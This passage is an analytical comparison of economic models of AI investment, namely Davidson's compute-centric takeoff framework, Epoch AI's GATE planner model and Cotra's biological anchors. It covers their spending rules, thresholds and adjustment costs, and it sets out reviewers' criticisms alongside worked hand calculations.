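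Extra money for hardware research has little effect at first, unlike a larger budget for computation. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research (all the research ever done) brings about five doublings of the FLOP that a dollar buys. If cumulative research grew at 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would double about every nine months. But past research makes up most of the total, so after yearly spending starts to grow at 17%, the total's growth rate takes about eight years to reach even 10% a year. For the first few years after wake-up, FLOP per dollar keeps doubling about every three years, much as before.

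Davidson suspects this is too slow. He finds it plausible that yearly hardware research would more than double in a single jump before settling into steady growth. His model has no such jump, because wake-up changes only growth rates. But he also doubts the field could use so much new money well all at once.

Growth in software research rises less, from about 20% a year to 25%. The *Takeoff speeds report* draws on estimates by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, which Davidson adjusted for inflation, of annual growth in research inputs in three areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2020. The estimates range from 20% in computer vision to 42% in work on graphs (networks of linked data points). Davidson took the lowest figure as the current rate, because he had also used it to estimate how much software research improves algorithms, then added a little for wake-up. He assumes that each doubling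 of cumulative software research doubles the efficiency of algorithms 1.25 times, so 25% growth in research raises efficiency by 31% a year.

Davidson's documents give different caps on hardware research. The *Takeoff speeds report* sets the cap at 3% of GWP, or about $2.5 trillion a year, which would allow about 20 years of growth at 17%. The summary sets it at 1%, which fits better with his other assumptions. He derived the $2.5 trillion from an industry selling $30 trillion of chips a year, which corresponds to his abandoned cap of 30% of GWP on world spending. With that cap at 10%, the same reasoning gives roughly 1% of GWP for research. Software research also has a ceiling, and the AIs that work on it can use at most about 20% of the world's computation.

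Davidson also assumes that these budgets tend to rise together. When he ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, he strongly correlated the growth rates of the different kinds of investment, so a run with fast-growing software research usually had fast-growing hardware research too.

### How AI-driven growth enlarges the budget

All spending in Davidson's model is a share of GWP, so a larger economy means a larger budget. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a simulation that calculates the economy's output at each step from its capital, labour, computation and level of automation. That output determines how much capital and computation are available at the next step. More computation allows larger training runs, which automate more tasks and raise output again.

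Once the largest run has reached its 10% share of computation, its budget grows at 19% plus the growth rate of GWP. In Davidson's example, GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, which raises the budget's growth from 22% to 26%. After ten years the budget is about one and a half times what it would otherwise have been, so a run that would have cost $90 billion costs about $135 billion. Faster economic growth also raises the cap, which is 1% of GWP.

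This feedback is weak at wake-up and very strong later. In Davidson's model, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks, and by at most 1/(1 − x)³, if AI labour on the automated tasks is unlimited. Automating 6% of tasks therefore raises output by 6% to 20%, and automating 50% multiplies it by two to eight. The following table uses Davidson's median doubling times for GWP at different points before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks, and adds the 19% to show what they imply for the largest run.

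| Years before full automation | GWP doubles in | Growth rate of GWP | Growth rate of the run's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% | 22% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8% | 27% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 29% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 99% | 118% |

Davidson warns that these GWP growth rates are almost certainly too high, because his model leaves out the time companies take to adopt AI. This omission has less effect on the slower growth rates five or ten years out, to which the feedback adds at most a few percentage points. In a simplified version of the model, he finds that automation matters for spending on computation only once AI does about 45% of cognitive tasks, and for research on chips and algorithms only once it does about 25%.

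This feedback is in some tension with the reasoning behind the 22%. Davidson based that rate on how fast the world can build chip factories, and a richer world does not automatically build them faster. He replies in a footnote that AI could increase chip production even if it had little effect on other parts of the economy. Elsewhere he suggests that AI could raise the output of existing factories and speed up the construction of new ones. If AI did neither, GWP could grow at 7% while spending at constant chip prices kept growing at about 22%.

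### Objections to the threshold

Investors can spend more before AI can automate 6% of tasks if they expect it to get there, and they are unlikely to all form that expectation at the same time. A gradual acceleration would probably be more realistic than a sudden one. Davidson partly anticipates this by setting wake-up, the point at which spending speeds up, well before AI has a large effect on the economy. He also says he is only trying to estimate how fast investment grows overall. That is a fair defence of the average pace, but it gives no reason to prefer 6% to 2% or 15%. He is more confident that wake-up will have happened by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks, because another of his rough calculations suggests that this much automation could add around $20 trillion to world output.

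The trigger could also come too early, because it measures what AI could do. A company may need years to reorganise its work around a capable model, and its suppliers and lenders may want to see revenue before they commit more money. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer rates the missing delays a medium-severity problem and asks Davidson to model them explicitly. Davidson agrees that delays would postpone the economic effects of early AI, but he expects them to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and fewer distrustful customers than products sold to the public. His definition of an automatable task also excludes any task that organisations would need more than a year to adapt to. But it assumes that they make adapting a priority, and many will have other priorities.

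Nobody can directly observe whether AI can automate 6% of tasks. Davidson accepts that this share is hard to measure, and he estimated its level at the time of writing from the size of the AI market. Because estimates of the market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and automating 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1%. This method is crude, because revenue lags behind ability for the same reasons that adoption does. It also makes the rule hard to refute, because if spending surges while AI revenue is small, a defender can say that AI's true abilities had already passed the threshold. The reviewer suggests running the model from 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years, but admits that Davidson probably chose some inputs to fit that period. The test would also provide little evidence about wake-up,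 because Davidson estimated that AI was still far below 6% at the end of the period.

A more technical objection is that the model can make AI reach 6% sooner when full automation turns out to be harder. Suppose new evidence shows that automating every cognitive task takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as Davidson assumed, while automating 20% takes the same amount as before. This shouldn't bring wake-up forward, because the easiest tasks are no easier to automate. But the model's code stretches a single curve over all the tasks, so widening the gap between 20% and 100% also widens the gap between 5% and 20%. The effective compute needed for 5% falls to about a twelfth of its earlier value, and wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. Davidson chose this shape partly so that the model could handle very different distances between 20% and 100%, and he doesn't expect the real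 relationship to follow it exactly. The date of wake-up is therefore less trustworthy than the growth rates before and after it.

Wake-up also can't be reversed. The largest training run on record never shrinks, so the share of tasks that AI can automate never falls back below 6%, and spending keeps growing at the higher rates until it reaches its caps. In the model, investors' losses on AI can't slow spending, and Davidson doesn't specifically address this beyond his general admission about incentives.

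These weaknesses matter less for the result Davidson cared about most, the time AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. When he varied each input in turn, neither the wake-up threshold nor the growth rates of investment were among the seven he judged most important for that result. This is partly because he measures from 20%, after the threshold has already triggered faster spending.

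## GATE: a planner chooses how much of world output goes to AI

In GATE, a planner bases AI spending on what AI will be able to do later, so spending can be high in the first simulated year even if AI earns almost nothing that year. The model has no preset growth rate, trigger or ceiling for this spending.

The only decision-maker in GATE's equations is a social planner who controls all of the world's output, chips and workers, although Epoch AI's documentation for the model refers to "investors" who know how automation will unfold.

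### Why GATE has a planner instead of a market

*GATE* uses a planner partly because a planner's problem is easier to compute, and partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about companies. A model with investors instead of a planner would also need companies, and its results would depend on how many of them make chips, how freely they set prices, and who owns the ideas their research produces.

Under certain conditions, this simplification doesn't change the result. The First Welfare Theorem, the subject of the textbook chapter *Welfare*, shows that markets can lead people who pursue only their own interests to an efficient outcome, where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In simple growth models, a planner would choose that same outcome. *Last remarks*, a set of notes on the Ramsey growth model that GATE extends, explains the trade-off. A planner who gives up some consumption this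 year gets back the extra capital, less wear, plus what it produces. A household that saves through a competitive market earns the same return, so it saves the same amount.

For the planner's choices to match those of a market economy, markets must be competitive, and investors must take into account how their investments affect other people. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, adds that markets must be sufficiently complete, which roughly means that people can trade claims on any future income. *Decentralizing the Ramsey/Cass-Koopmans Model*, a text by economists at Johns Hopkins University, calls the conditions for such a match "very special".

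AI meets these conditions poorly. Rivals can often copy a better algorithm, so the company that paid for the research receives only part of its value. Golub names research as the main case where the planner's and the market's outcomes differ, although good enough markets for intellectual property could in principle correct this. A few companies also dominate the supply of advanced chips. And because GATE has a single representative household, its planner's choices don't depend on whether AI's earnings go to the owners of chips or to workers who have lost their wages.

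Economists have long read this kind of model in two ways. *Optimal Growth* says that Frank Ramsey first used it in 1928 to work out how much a society ought to save, and that later economists used the same mathematics to describe how economies actually grow. Golub thinks GATE doesn't present its planner as a stand-in for the market, but the GATE paper suggests that the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive. If the path is a forecast and the planner spends far more than the world does, the gap is evidence against the model. If the path is a standard for what the world should spend, the same gap suggests that the world spends too little.

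### The planner's objective and yearly budget

The planner chooses the path of spending that maximises this sum over all future time:

∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c(t) is consumption per worker in year t, β is the discount rate, g is the population growth rate and η is relative risk aversion. The formula adds up people's welfare from consumption in every year, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate of 5% and population growth of 0.25%, the weight shrinks at 4.75% a year, so welfare twenty years from now counts 39% as much as welfare today.

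The fraction in the formula makes an extra dollar worth less to richer people. The value of that dollar is proportional to c^(−η), so at GATE's default η of 1.45, doubling a household's consumption reduces the value of its next dollar to 37% of what it was. The name "risk aversion" for η is misleading because the standard version of GATE contains no risk. In that version, η only determines how willing the household is to consume less in one year to consume more in another. Epoch AI based the default value on studies of this willingness. The American studies imply a value of about 1.7, but Epoch AI chose a lower one because people in richer countries shift consumption between years more readily.

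The planner also has to stay within a budget each year:

L(t)c(t) + I_Q(t) + I_H(t) + I_S(t) + I_K(t) ≤ Y(t)

Y(t) is gross world product and L(t) is the number of workers, so the first term is the world's total consumption. The other four terms are investment in computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. None of them can be negative. AI spending is the sum of I_Q, I_H and I_S, and every extra dollar of it must come from consumption or ordinary capital in the same year.

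These are the main economic defaults:

| Quantity | Default |
|---|---|
| Gross world product | $110 trillion a year |
| Discount rate (β) | 5% a year |
| Relative risk aversion (η) | 1.45 |
| Population growth (g) | 0.25% a year |
| Stock of ordinary capital | $450 trillion |
| Starting investment in computing hardware | $200 billion a year |
| Starting hardware research | $100 billion a year |
| Starting software research | $5 billion a year |

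The three AI items add up to 0.28% of world output. Epoch AI based the $200 billion figure on the roughly $50 billion that major AI firms spent each quarter in 2024. This figure describes the starting point and doesn't constrain the planner's choices.

The second version of the paper, from March 2025, gives two different values for some defaults. Its tables have the figures above, but the explanations beside them put world output at $105 trillion, risk aversion at 1.5 and software research at $10 billion. Epoch AI's documentation matches the tables. Using 1.5 instead of 1.45 for risk aversion hardly matters. If consumption fell by a quarter, the value of a further dollar would rise by 54% instead of 52%.

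A larger limitation is that the planner measures welfare only by consumption over time. Golub points out that AI research can also do harm, for example through dangerous weapons or political instability, and that the companies doing the research have little reason to take this into account. GATE's planner also ignores these harms when it compares plans.

### What an extra dollar of computing does

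At 2025 prices, an extra dollar spent on hardware buys chips that perform about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year, or somewhat less if the world is expanding chip production quickly. About 30% of the chips fail or become obsolete each year. But software efficiency at first rises by 70% a year, and old chips can run the better software, so after one year the remaining chips do 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19 times as much useful work as all of them did when new.

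Some of this computation goes to training, which increases the size of the largest training run. The share of tasks that AI can automate rises with the logarithm of that run's effective compute. With the default values, the share starts rising at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Each tenfold increase in between automates another 15% of tasks.

The world starts well below that range. GATE's largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model counts this as about 300 times larger, because AI can handle harder tasks if it computes for longer on each one. Even so, the run has to grow about another 230-fold before AI can automate any task beyond the initial 10%, and until then training adds nothing to output.

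Computation for running AI pays off sooner. GATE converts it into "digital workers", each doing as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest task, which Epoch AI modelled on reading printed characters, and about 10²⁴ for the hardest. At 2025 efficiency, a dollar's worth of chips could do the work of 1,000 people on the easiest task. The hardest task would take $1 million of chips per digital worker, even if AI were capable of it.

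More digital workers then raise output, but with diminishing returns, because the economy needs all of its tasks. A construction company with unlimited free accounting still needs builders. Suppose AI labour were unlimited for a fraction f of tasks, people moved to the remaining ones, and ordinary capital stayed the same. Under GATE's default values, output would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − f)^1.65. Automating 30% of tasks would then raise output by at most 80%, and automating half would roughly triple it.

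The planner divides the larger output in the same way as before, and some of it buys more chips. Ryan Greenblatt, another reviewer, thinks GATE represents this cycle of earning money from automation and investing it in chip factories better than earlier models, including Davidson's. But he objects that while more money for research brings faster progress in GATE, there is no separate effect from AI becoming a better researcher than people are. If AI does speed up research in this way, a dollar spent on computing is worth more than it is in GATE.

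### Why the planner spends early

The planner moves money between uses until the last dollar in each adds the same amount to lifetime welfare. To be worthwhile, an investment must therefore earn at least the following return:

required return = β + η × growth rate of consumption per worker

The required return is 5% if consumption is flat. It rises to 7.9% if consumption grows by 2% a year, and to 34% if it grows by 20%, because people who will soon be much richer have less reason to save. Epoch AI based its 5% on the 3% to 7% rates that developed countries use to discount consumption itself. Those rates already allow for growth, so GATE's planner is more impatient than this evidence supports. A lower discount rate (β) would make AI spending even higher.

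AI can meet this threshold because full automation would be so valuable. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the total pay of the world's workers at about $50 trillion a year. AI that could do every job would earn much of that sum, so having it one year sooner would be worth tens of trillions of dollars. Most of this need not come at workers' expense. In GATE, a digital workforce as large as the human one would double the supply of labour and raise output by 57%, or about $63 trillion a year.

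Spending more on AI means that people consume less in the meantime. The world saves about 27% of its output, which leaves about $80 trillion a year for consumption. Each additional cut to consumption hurts more than the last, because a dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as people consume less. Cutting consumption by a quarter would free $20 trillion but make a further dollar of it 0.75^(−1.45), or about 1.5, times as valuable.

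A rough calculation can illustrate how the costs and benefits compare, though it is not a run of the model. It assumes that full automation is 16 years away at the current level of hardware spending and would add $50 trillion a year to output, and that consumption would otherwise stay flat until full automation. At GATE's starting rates, progress in chips and software multiplies the effective compute that a dollar buys by about 2.2 each year, so spending ten times as much reaches any given level of effective compute about three years sooner. The table shows costs and benefits in today's dollars, using the planner's discount rate and risk aversion. It leaves out the extra cost of expanding chip production quickly.

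| Hardware spending per year | Full automation after | Cost in lost consumption | Value of earlier automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 trillion | 16 years | none | none |
| $2 trillion | 13 years | $17 trillion | $51 trillion |
| $20 trillion | 10 years | $191 trillion | $110 trillion |

Spending ten times as much brings benefits worth three times the cost. Spending a hundred times as much isn't worth the cost, because the second tenfold increase costs about ten times as much as the first and again saves only three years. On these assumptions, the planner should spend trillions of dollars a year but not tens of trillions.

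GATE's planner invests much more, about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, according to Potlogea and Ho. One reason is that the calculation above understates the benefits. It counts no benefits before full automation, but in Potlogea and Ho's simulations economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It also caps the gain at $50 trillion a year, although the planner can keep adding digital workers.

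The calculation also overstates the cost, because it assumes all the money comes out of consumption. The announcement of *GATE* describes a large shift of resources from ordinary capital to chip factories and data centres, and attributes this to the huge incentive to automate sooner.

GATE's default values give the planner a reason to cut ordinary investment even without AI. In the model, a 1% increase in ordinary capital raises output by 0.35%. With $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of output, another dollar of capital produces 0.35 × 110 / 450, or 8.6 cents a year. Depreciation is 6.5 cents of that, leaving a return of 2.1%. The planner requires at least 5% when consumption is flat, so it would let ordinary capital shrink. Skipping a whole year of ordinary investment would free about $30 trillion and reduce the next year's output by only about 2%. Part of GATE's early AI spending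 may therefore reflect how little ordinary capital earns in the model.

The planner also has reason to start early because buying many chips at once is extremely expensive in GATE. Without that cost, the planner might wait and buy most of the chips shortly before they are needed, since chips improve every year.

### How the software finds the best plan

GATE can't be solved exactly on paper, so its software searches for a solution numerically. For each year, the planner chooses how to split output among the five uses and how to split computation between training and running AI. Each set of shares has to add up to 100%, which leaves five free choices per year. The software plans 160 years ahead, for a total of 800 choices, but treats only the first 80 years as the planning period. The 160-year horizon approximates an infinite one. If the plan stopped at 80 years, the planner would have no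 reason to invest shortly before the end. Epoch AI found that horizons longer than 160 years made a negligible difference.

The search uses gradient descent, the same general method used to train AI models. The software starts with a guess for all 800 choices and calculates the household's lifetime welfare. It then works out how a small change in each choice would affect that total, adjusts all the choices slightly to raise it, and repeats. It stops when further changes bring almost no improvement or it reaches a set number of rounds. Simpler formulas determine which tasks the human and digital workers do.

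This method can get stuck on a plan that no small change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better. The second version of the paper has an unfinished drafting note that suggests explaining how the software avoids this, but it does describe two checks. The first solves the problem again with a much simpler type of plan, which should never beat the full solution. The second changes the welfare formula at very high levels of consumption, where extra dollars add so little value that the search could have too little to guide it, and tests whether this leads to a better plan. These checks can expose some bad solutions but can't prove that a plan is the best.

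Epoch AI warns that results become unreliable for some parameter values, and the simulation never finished for one setting Greenblatt tried. Risk aversion needs particular care because values very close to 1 or very high can disrupt the search. This makes it harder to test how much the forecast depends on the household's preferences.

In the standard version, the planner also has perfect foresight, so it knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task. It sets spending for every year at the start, so disappointing products or a fall in share prices cannot change the plan. It keeps paying for larger training runs throughout the 230-fold increase that automates no new tasks, whereas real investors would have to judge during those years whether any payoff was coming.

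## What restrains spending in GATE and why it still exceeds real spending

GATE's planner faces rising costs if it expands the stock of chips quickly, and diminishing returns if it spends more on research. Even so, in the default version it puts about 24% of GWP into AI in 2025, over 80 times the spending that Epoch AI entered as the starting point. Two optional additions to the model make the planner more cautious but close only part of the gap.

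### What it costs to expand quickly

Adjustment costs are the extra cost of expanding a stock of equipment quickly. *GATE* calculates the total cost of a year's new chips as:

I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × I_q × H / Q)^χ − 1)

Q is the existing stock of computing, and H is the computing that a dollar buys when purchases aren't rushed. I_q is what the new chips would cost at that price, and I_Q is what they actually cost. The exponent χ, with a default of 4, sets how steeply costs rise. The timescale a, with a default of 2 years, sets how soon the rise becomes significant.

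The formula is easier to read as a price. If x stands for the new chips as a fraction of the existing stock, the average chip costs this multiple of its undisturbed price:

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / (8x)

If the planner adds computing equal to the whole existing stock within a year, x is 1 and the multiple is (81 − 1) / 8, or 10. Just replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs (1.6⁴ − 1) / 2.4, or about 2.3, times the undisturbed price. The last chip adds more to total spending than the average chip does, because buying it raises the price of all the others.

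| New chips, as a share of the stock | Change in the stock after wear | Average price multiple | Price multiple of the last chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | +20% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | +70% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | +170% | 39 | 125 |

Ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, is much easier to expand. GATE uses an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year for it, so doubling the stock costs only 1.5 times the normal price.

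The formula makes delay expensive. Suppose the planner wants 2.9 times as much computing in two years. It can buy as much computing each year as it has at the start of that year. If it instead only replaces worn-out chips in the first year and leaves the expansion to the second, it pays about four times as much in total. A year's improvement in chip technology offsets little of the extra cost.

Adjustment costs also limit the number of chips bought far more than the amount spent. When expansion is fast, total cost rises with roughly the fourth power of the quantity, so ten times the money buys only about 1.8 times as many chips. GATE begins with 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI, which would cost $10 billion at the price before adjustment costs. If that is the whole stock, $200 billion buys new chips equal to 1.3 times the stock, and $10 trillion buys 4.2 times the stock, so spending fifty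 times as much gets the planner 3.3 times as many chips. If the starting stock were ten times larger, the same fiftyfold increase in spending would get 4.2 times as many. A planner who values early automation highly enough still pays the higher price.

This example also shows a problem with the calibration. Epoch AI based the undisturbed price on what Nvidia's H100 chip sold for when the market was already growing very fast. That price probably already included a premium for haste, and the formula adds another.

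Epoch AI has some evidence for the two-year timescale from a study of 635 chip-factory projects, which found that construction took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region. The exponent is closer to a guess. Epoch AI chose 4 because the supply chain for AI chips is harder to expand than ordinary capital. Users can set the exponent between 3 and 5 and the timescale between one and four years. Across those ranges, adding an amount equal to the existing stock in a year costs from 2.3 to 156 times the undisturbed price.

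Golub, in a review of GATE, calls some of its cost assumptions controversial, including those about adjustment costs, and asks for a clearer justification of the formula. Greenblatt asks whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories, or eventually bypass the existing supply chain. GATE keeps the exponent and timescale fixed however capable AI becomes. Greenblatt thinks this is one reason the model understates later progress. Keeping them fixed could also inflate early spending, because a planner who expected expansion to become cheaper would have a reason to wait.

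The model also has a physical limit on computing of 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on the heat that the Earth can safely absorb. This limit is twenty billion times the starting level, so it does not affect spending in 2025.

### A planner who underrates research

Research has no adjustment costs in GATE, so the planner can multiply the research budget a hundredfold in the first year. Diminishing returns restrain this spending, because the pace of progress rises only with spending to the power of 0.14. Ten times the budget speeds up progress by 38%. Progress also slows as chips and algorithms approach their assumed limits. For algorithms, the default limit is 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025. Once they are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, which is halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, the limit alone halves the pace.

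Users can switch on a research wedge, which makes the planner undervalue research. It represents companies that spend too little on research because rivals get part of the benefit. At the default value of 8, the planner assumes that $8 of research spending will achieve only what $1 actually does. Users can set the wedge anywhere from 2 to 20.

The software first finds the best plan under this false belief, then runs the economy on that plan with the true returns to research. Chips and algorithms improve faster than the planner expected, but the planner never revises the plan. Epoch AI considered letting it plan again every year, which would have required far more computation. Its documentation describes a harsher wedge that also lowers the true returns, which conflicts with the procedure in the paper.

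A planner who divides research spending by a wedge of 10 expects progress to be only 28% slower, because the exponent is 0.14 and 10^(−0.14) is 0.72. This calculation follows the paper's verbal description. The printed formula omits one division by the wedge and, taken literally, would make research look more rewarding.

The wedge also covers only research on hardware and software, so the planner still counts the full benefit of every chip and training run. But a trained model, like an algorithm, is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, and competitors can train cheaper models to imitate it. A company that pays for a training run may therefore lose some of the benefit to others.

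### A planner who doubts full automation

With the second addition, the planner is no longer certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task, and instead assigns probabilities to several ceilings on automation. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, the planner assigns a 50% chance to automation stopping at half of all tasks, 30% to it stopping at 80%, and 20% to there being no ceiling.

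These possibilities look identical until AI can do half of all tasks. After that, the planner rules out the lowest ceiling and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion, so 30% and 20% become 60% and 40%. (The documentation gives 55% and 45% because it divides the discarded 50% equally, but the paper's formula keeps the proportions.) After AI passes 80%, the planner is certain of full automation. At each stage, the planner chooses the spending that gives the highest expected welfare, taking into account what it may learn later.

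The planner learns slowly. If it suspects a ceiling at 30% of tasks, the largest training run has to grow nearly 5,000-fold from its level at the start of 2025 before the planner finds out whether the ceiling is real. The planner also never finds that a lower ceiling is real, because the true ceiling in a simulation is always the highest one it considered possible. A planner that gives full automation any chance therefore eventually sees it happen.

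This doubt is narrow, because the planner still knows exactly how much effective compute each further task requires, up to the ceiling. Real investors don't know that, and Epoch AI considers values from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ effective FLOP for full automation. An investor who thought the requirement might be 10⁴¹ would have to allow for a much longer wait before any payoff.

### How much the additions lower spending

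Potlogea and Ho ran GATE with a wedge of 10, slightly above the default, and then added a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks. The table shows their results and the earlier figure from the announcement of *GATE*.

| Version of GATE | AI investment in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Default, as announced in March 2025 | 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion |
| Default, according to Potlogea and Ho in June 2025 | 24%, about $25 trillion |
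| With a wedge of 10 | barely changed |
| With a wedge of 10 and a 50% chance of a ceiling at 30% of tasks | about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion |

The two default figures may differ because Epoch AI changed the model or its settings between March and June. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* describes over a fifth of yearly output going into AI even under uncertainty. That share is higher than the 15% in the table, so the report presumably refers to a case with less uncertainty.

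A 50% chance of a low ceiling on automation reduces spending by only about three-eighths, because automation up to that ceiling could still raise output by up to 80%. To reduce spending much further, a user would have to make the planner uncertain that AI will reach even the low ceiling.

Even 15% of GWP is more than 50 times the $305 billion that Epoch AI entered for 2025. Calibrating the initial share of automated tasks doesn't prevent this jump because, according to the documentation, the calibration matches only what the world spends on running AI. The planner, however, invests for future automation. Nothing else ties first-year spending to past spending, so the planner can move trillions of dollars out of consumption and ordinary investment at once, without needing approval from shareholders or voters.

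### Explanations for the gap

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for why real investors spend so much less, but admit that they can't identify the main one. The first is that AI companies capture only a small part of the benefits they create. They doubt that this explains much, because the wedge hardly changed the result. That test is weaker than they suggest, because it made the planner only moderately more pessimistic about research and didn't change its view of training runs.

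They also suggest that investors may expect regulation to slow AI adoption, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. Investors may not know the cost of automating physical work, which requires robots. GATE leaves robots out, and the announcement of *GATE* links its unrealistic 20% figure to the assumption that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task.

The remaining explanations are psychological. People tend to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, expect the future to resemble the past, and follow what others are doing. If these habits explain why real spending is lower than GATE's, the world is missing an opportunity, but investors may be right and GATE wrong if the explanation is robots.

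Competition can push spending above the planner's level, which complicates the comparison. Golub notes that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overinvest in research to secure a monopoly. In a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss a related problem: GATE's planner never trains the same model twice, while rival companies duplicate much of each other's work. Benzell would divide GATE's training figures by five to account for the five leading developers. Fradkin guesses that companies' failure to capture the benefits of their research matters more than racing does. If he is wrong, the low level of actual spending is even harder to explain.

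### Underinvestment or a faulty model

Potlogea and Ho conclude that GATE is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They argue that if the model is even roughly right, AI spending is too cautious and talk of a bubble is mistaken. They add that the harm AI development can do must be weighed against the case for spending more, and concede that GATE may be wrong in important ways that investors can see.

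The model's short-term growth forecast supports that second possibility. The default simulation, in which the planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasons that even if AI could do any non-physical task tomorrow, only about a quarter of work could be automated without new physical equipment. Such growth would require automating nearly all of that quarter within two years.

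GATE's planner spends early in order to benefit early, so a shortage of robots that delayed the benefits would lower its spending in 2025. If the delay were ten years, discounting alone would reduce the value of the benefits by 38%. The planner would also have a reason to buy chips later, when they are better. It is unclear whether these effects would bring 2025 spending anywhere near the actual level.

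Benzell mainly objects to GATE's planner. He argues that its welfare calculation does little except determine how much the world saves, and that it does so unrealistically. Actual saving depends on people's ages, government deficits, and political decisions such as whether to launch a national AI project. It also depends on who earns the income, because owners of capital may save a different share than workers do, and GATE leaves this out by modeling a single household. Benzell would let users set the saving rate themselves, and says he told Epoch AI this while it was developing the model.

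A fixed saving rate would make the model easier to understand, but it wouldn't rule out spending $25 trillion on AI. The world already saves about 27% of its output, more than the 24% that the planner puts into AI. With saving held at today's rate, a planner could reach $25 trillion by cutting almost all investment in buildings, roads and ordinary machines. A realistic model would also have to limit how quickly money can move from those uses into AI.

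Other critics think GATE is too conservative. Potlogea and Ho report that some AI researchers expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without much more hardware, which GATE cannot represent. Greenblatt points out that GATE also includes no computing for research experiments, which he believes use more computing than training or useful deployment does. If experiments are that valuable, a dollar spent on chips is worth more than in GATE, and the gap between optimal and actual spending is probably wider.

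Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. Fradkin likewise values the model mainly for giving economists and AI researchers a common set of assumptions to argue about. On that view, the model's useful result is that investors who expect AI to replace most labour have reason to spend heavily on it before it earns much. The $25 trillion figure depends on too many doubtful details to show how far actual spending falls short.

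Interest rates could help to show which explanation is right. The GATE model has no interest rates, but *GATE* proposes a market version that would include them, partly because they reflect expectations and so would allow an earlier check on the model. Actual interest rates are far below the 34% return that the model's planner requires when consumption grows by 20% a year. If investors foresaw such a boom but held back because rivals or tax collectors would take the profits, people would still want to borrow against their future wealth, and rates would rise. Low rates therefore suggest that most investors don't expect the boom, though those investors could be wrong.

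## The three rules compared on the same starting figures

Suppose that in 2025 the largest training run costs $1 billion, the world invests $200 billion in computing, and GWP is $110 trillion. The $1 billion is Cotra's forecast for that year, and the other figures are GATE's defaults. The models' own starting points differ widely. Davidson's growth rates for the 2020s, for example, imply a largest run of only about $100 million in 2025. When all three rules start from the same figures, any gap between the paths comes from the rules themselves.

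The results below are hand calculations, not output from the models' software. They leave out inflation and any extra economic growth that AI causes.

### Three paths from one starting point

Under Cotra's rule, the run's cost doubles every two years, so it reaches $5.7 billion in 2030, $32 billion in 2035 and $181 billion in 2040.

In Davidson's framework, spending depends on when wake-up happens. If wake-up is immediate, the training run starts at 0.5% of world spending on computing ($1 billion out of $200 billion). That share triples each year until it reaches Davidson's 10% cap after 2.7 years. The run's budget then grows with world spending, at 22% a year. The run costs $60 billion in 2030, $181 billion in 2035 and $542 billion in 2040.

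Davidson's run costs 14 times as much as Cotra's in 2027, when Davidson's share reaches its cap, but only three times as much in 2040. The gap narrows because Cotra's two-year doubling is a growth rate of 35%, compared with 22% for Davidson's run after the cap. Cotra's run never catches up, because its spending reaches a ceiling in 2042 and then grows by only 3% a year.

The 10% cap is the least certain number in this calculation, and every later figure is proportional to it. If no developer could get more than 3% of the world's computing for one run, that run would cost $18 billion in 2030. The timing of wake-up matters less, because even at the rates Davidson assumes before wake-up, spending on a run would grow from $1 billion to about $43 billion by 2030.

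GATE's planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in the first year. That total includes research and covers the whole economy, so it isn't comparable to Davidson's $60 billion for a single run. The closest match in Davidson's framework is world spending on computation, which starts at $200 billion and is capped at 10% of GWP, initially $11 trillion. Even allowing for the research in GATE's total, its planner starts at roughly twice that initial cap. On Davidson's path, world spending on computation would not reach $25 trillion until about 2052.

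| | Biological anchors | Compute-centric framework | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity the rule sets | Cost of computation for the largest run | World spending on computation, and the share one run uses | All investment in chips and AI research |
| Start in 2025 | $1 billion | $200 billion, with 0.5% for the largest run | Chosen by the planner: about $25 trillion |
| Growth | Doubles every 2 years | World spending grows 22% a year; the run's share triples yearly | Whatever path maximises welfare |
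| Trigger | None | AI can automate 6% of tasks | None |
| Ceiling | 1% of frontier GDP | 10% of GWP for the world, 1% for one run | Total output |
| Feedback from output | None | Budgets and ceilings rise with GWP | Higher output leaves more to invest |
| Largest run in 2030 | $5.7 billion | $60 billion | No separate budget |
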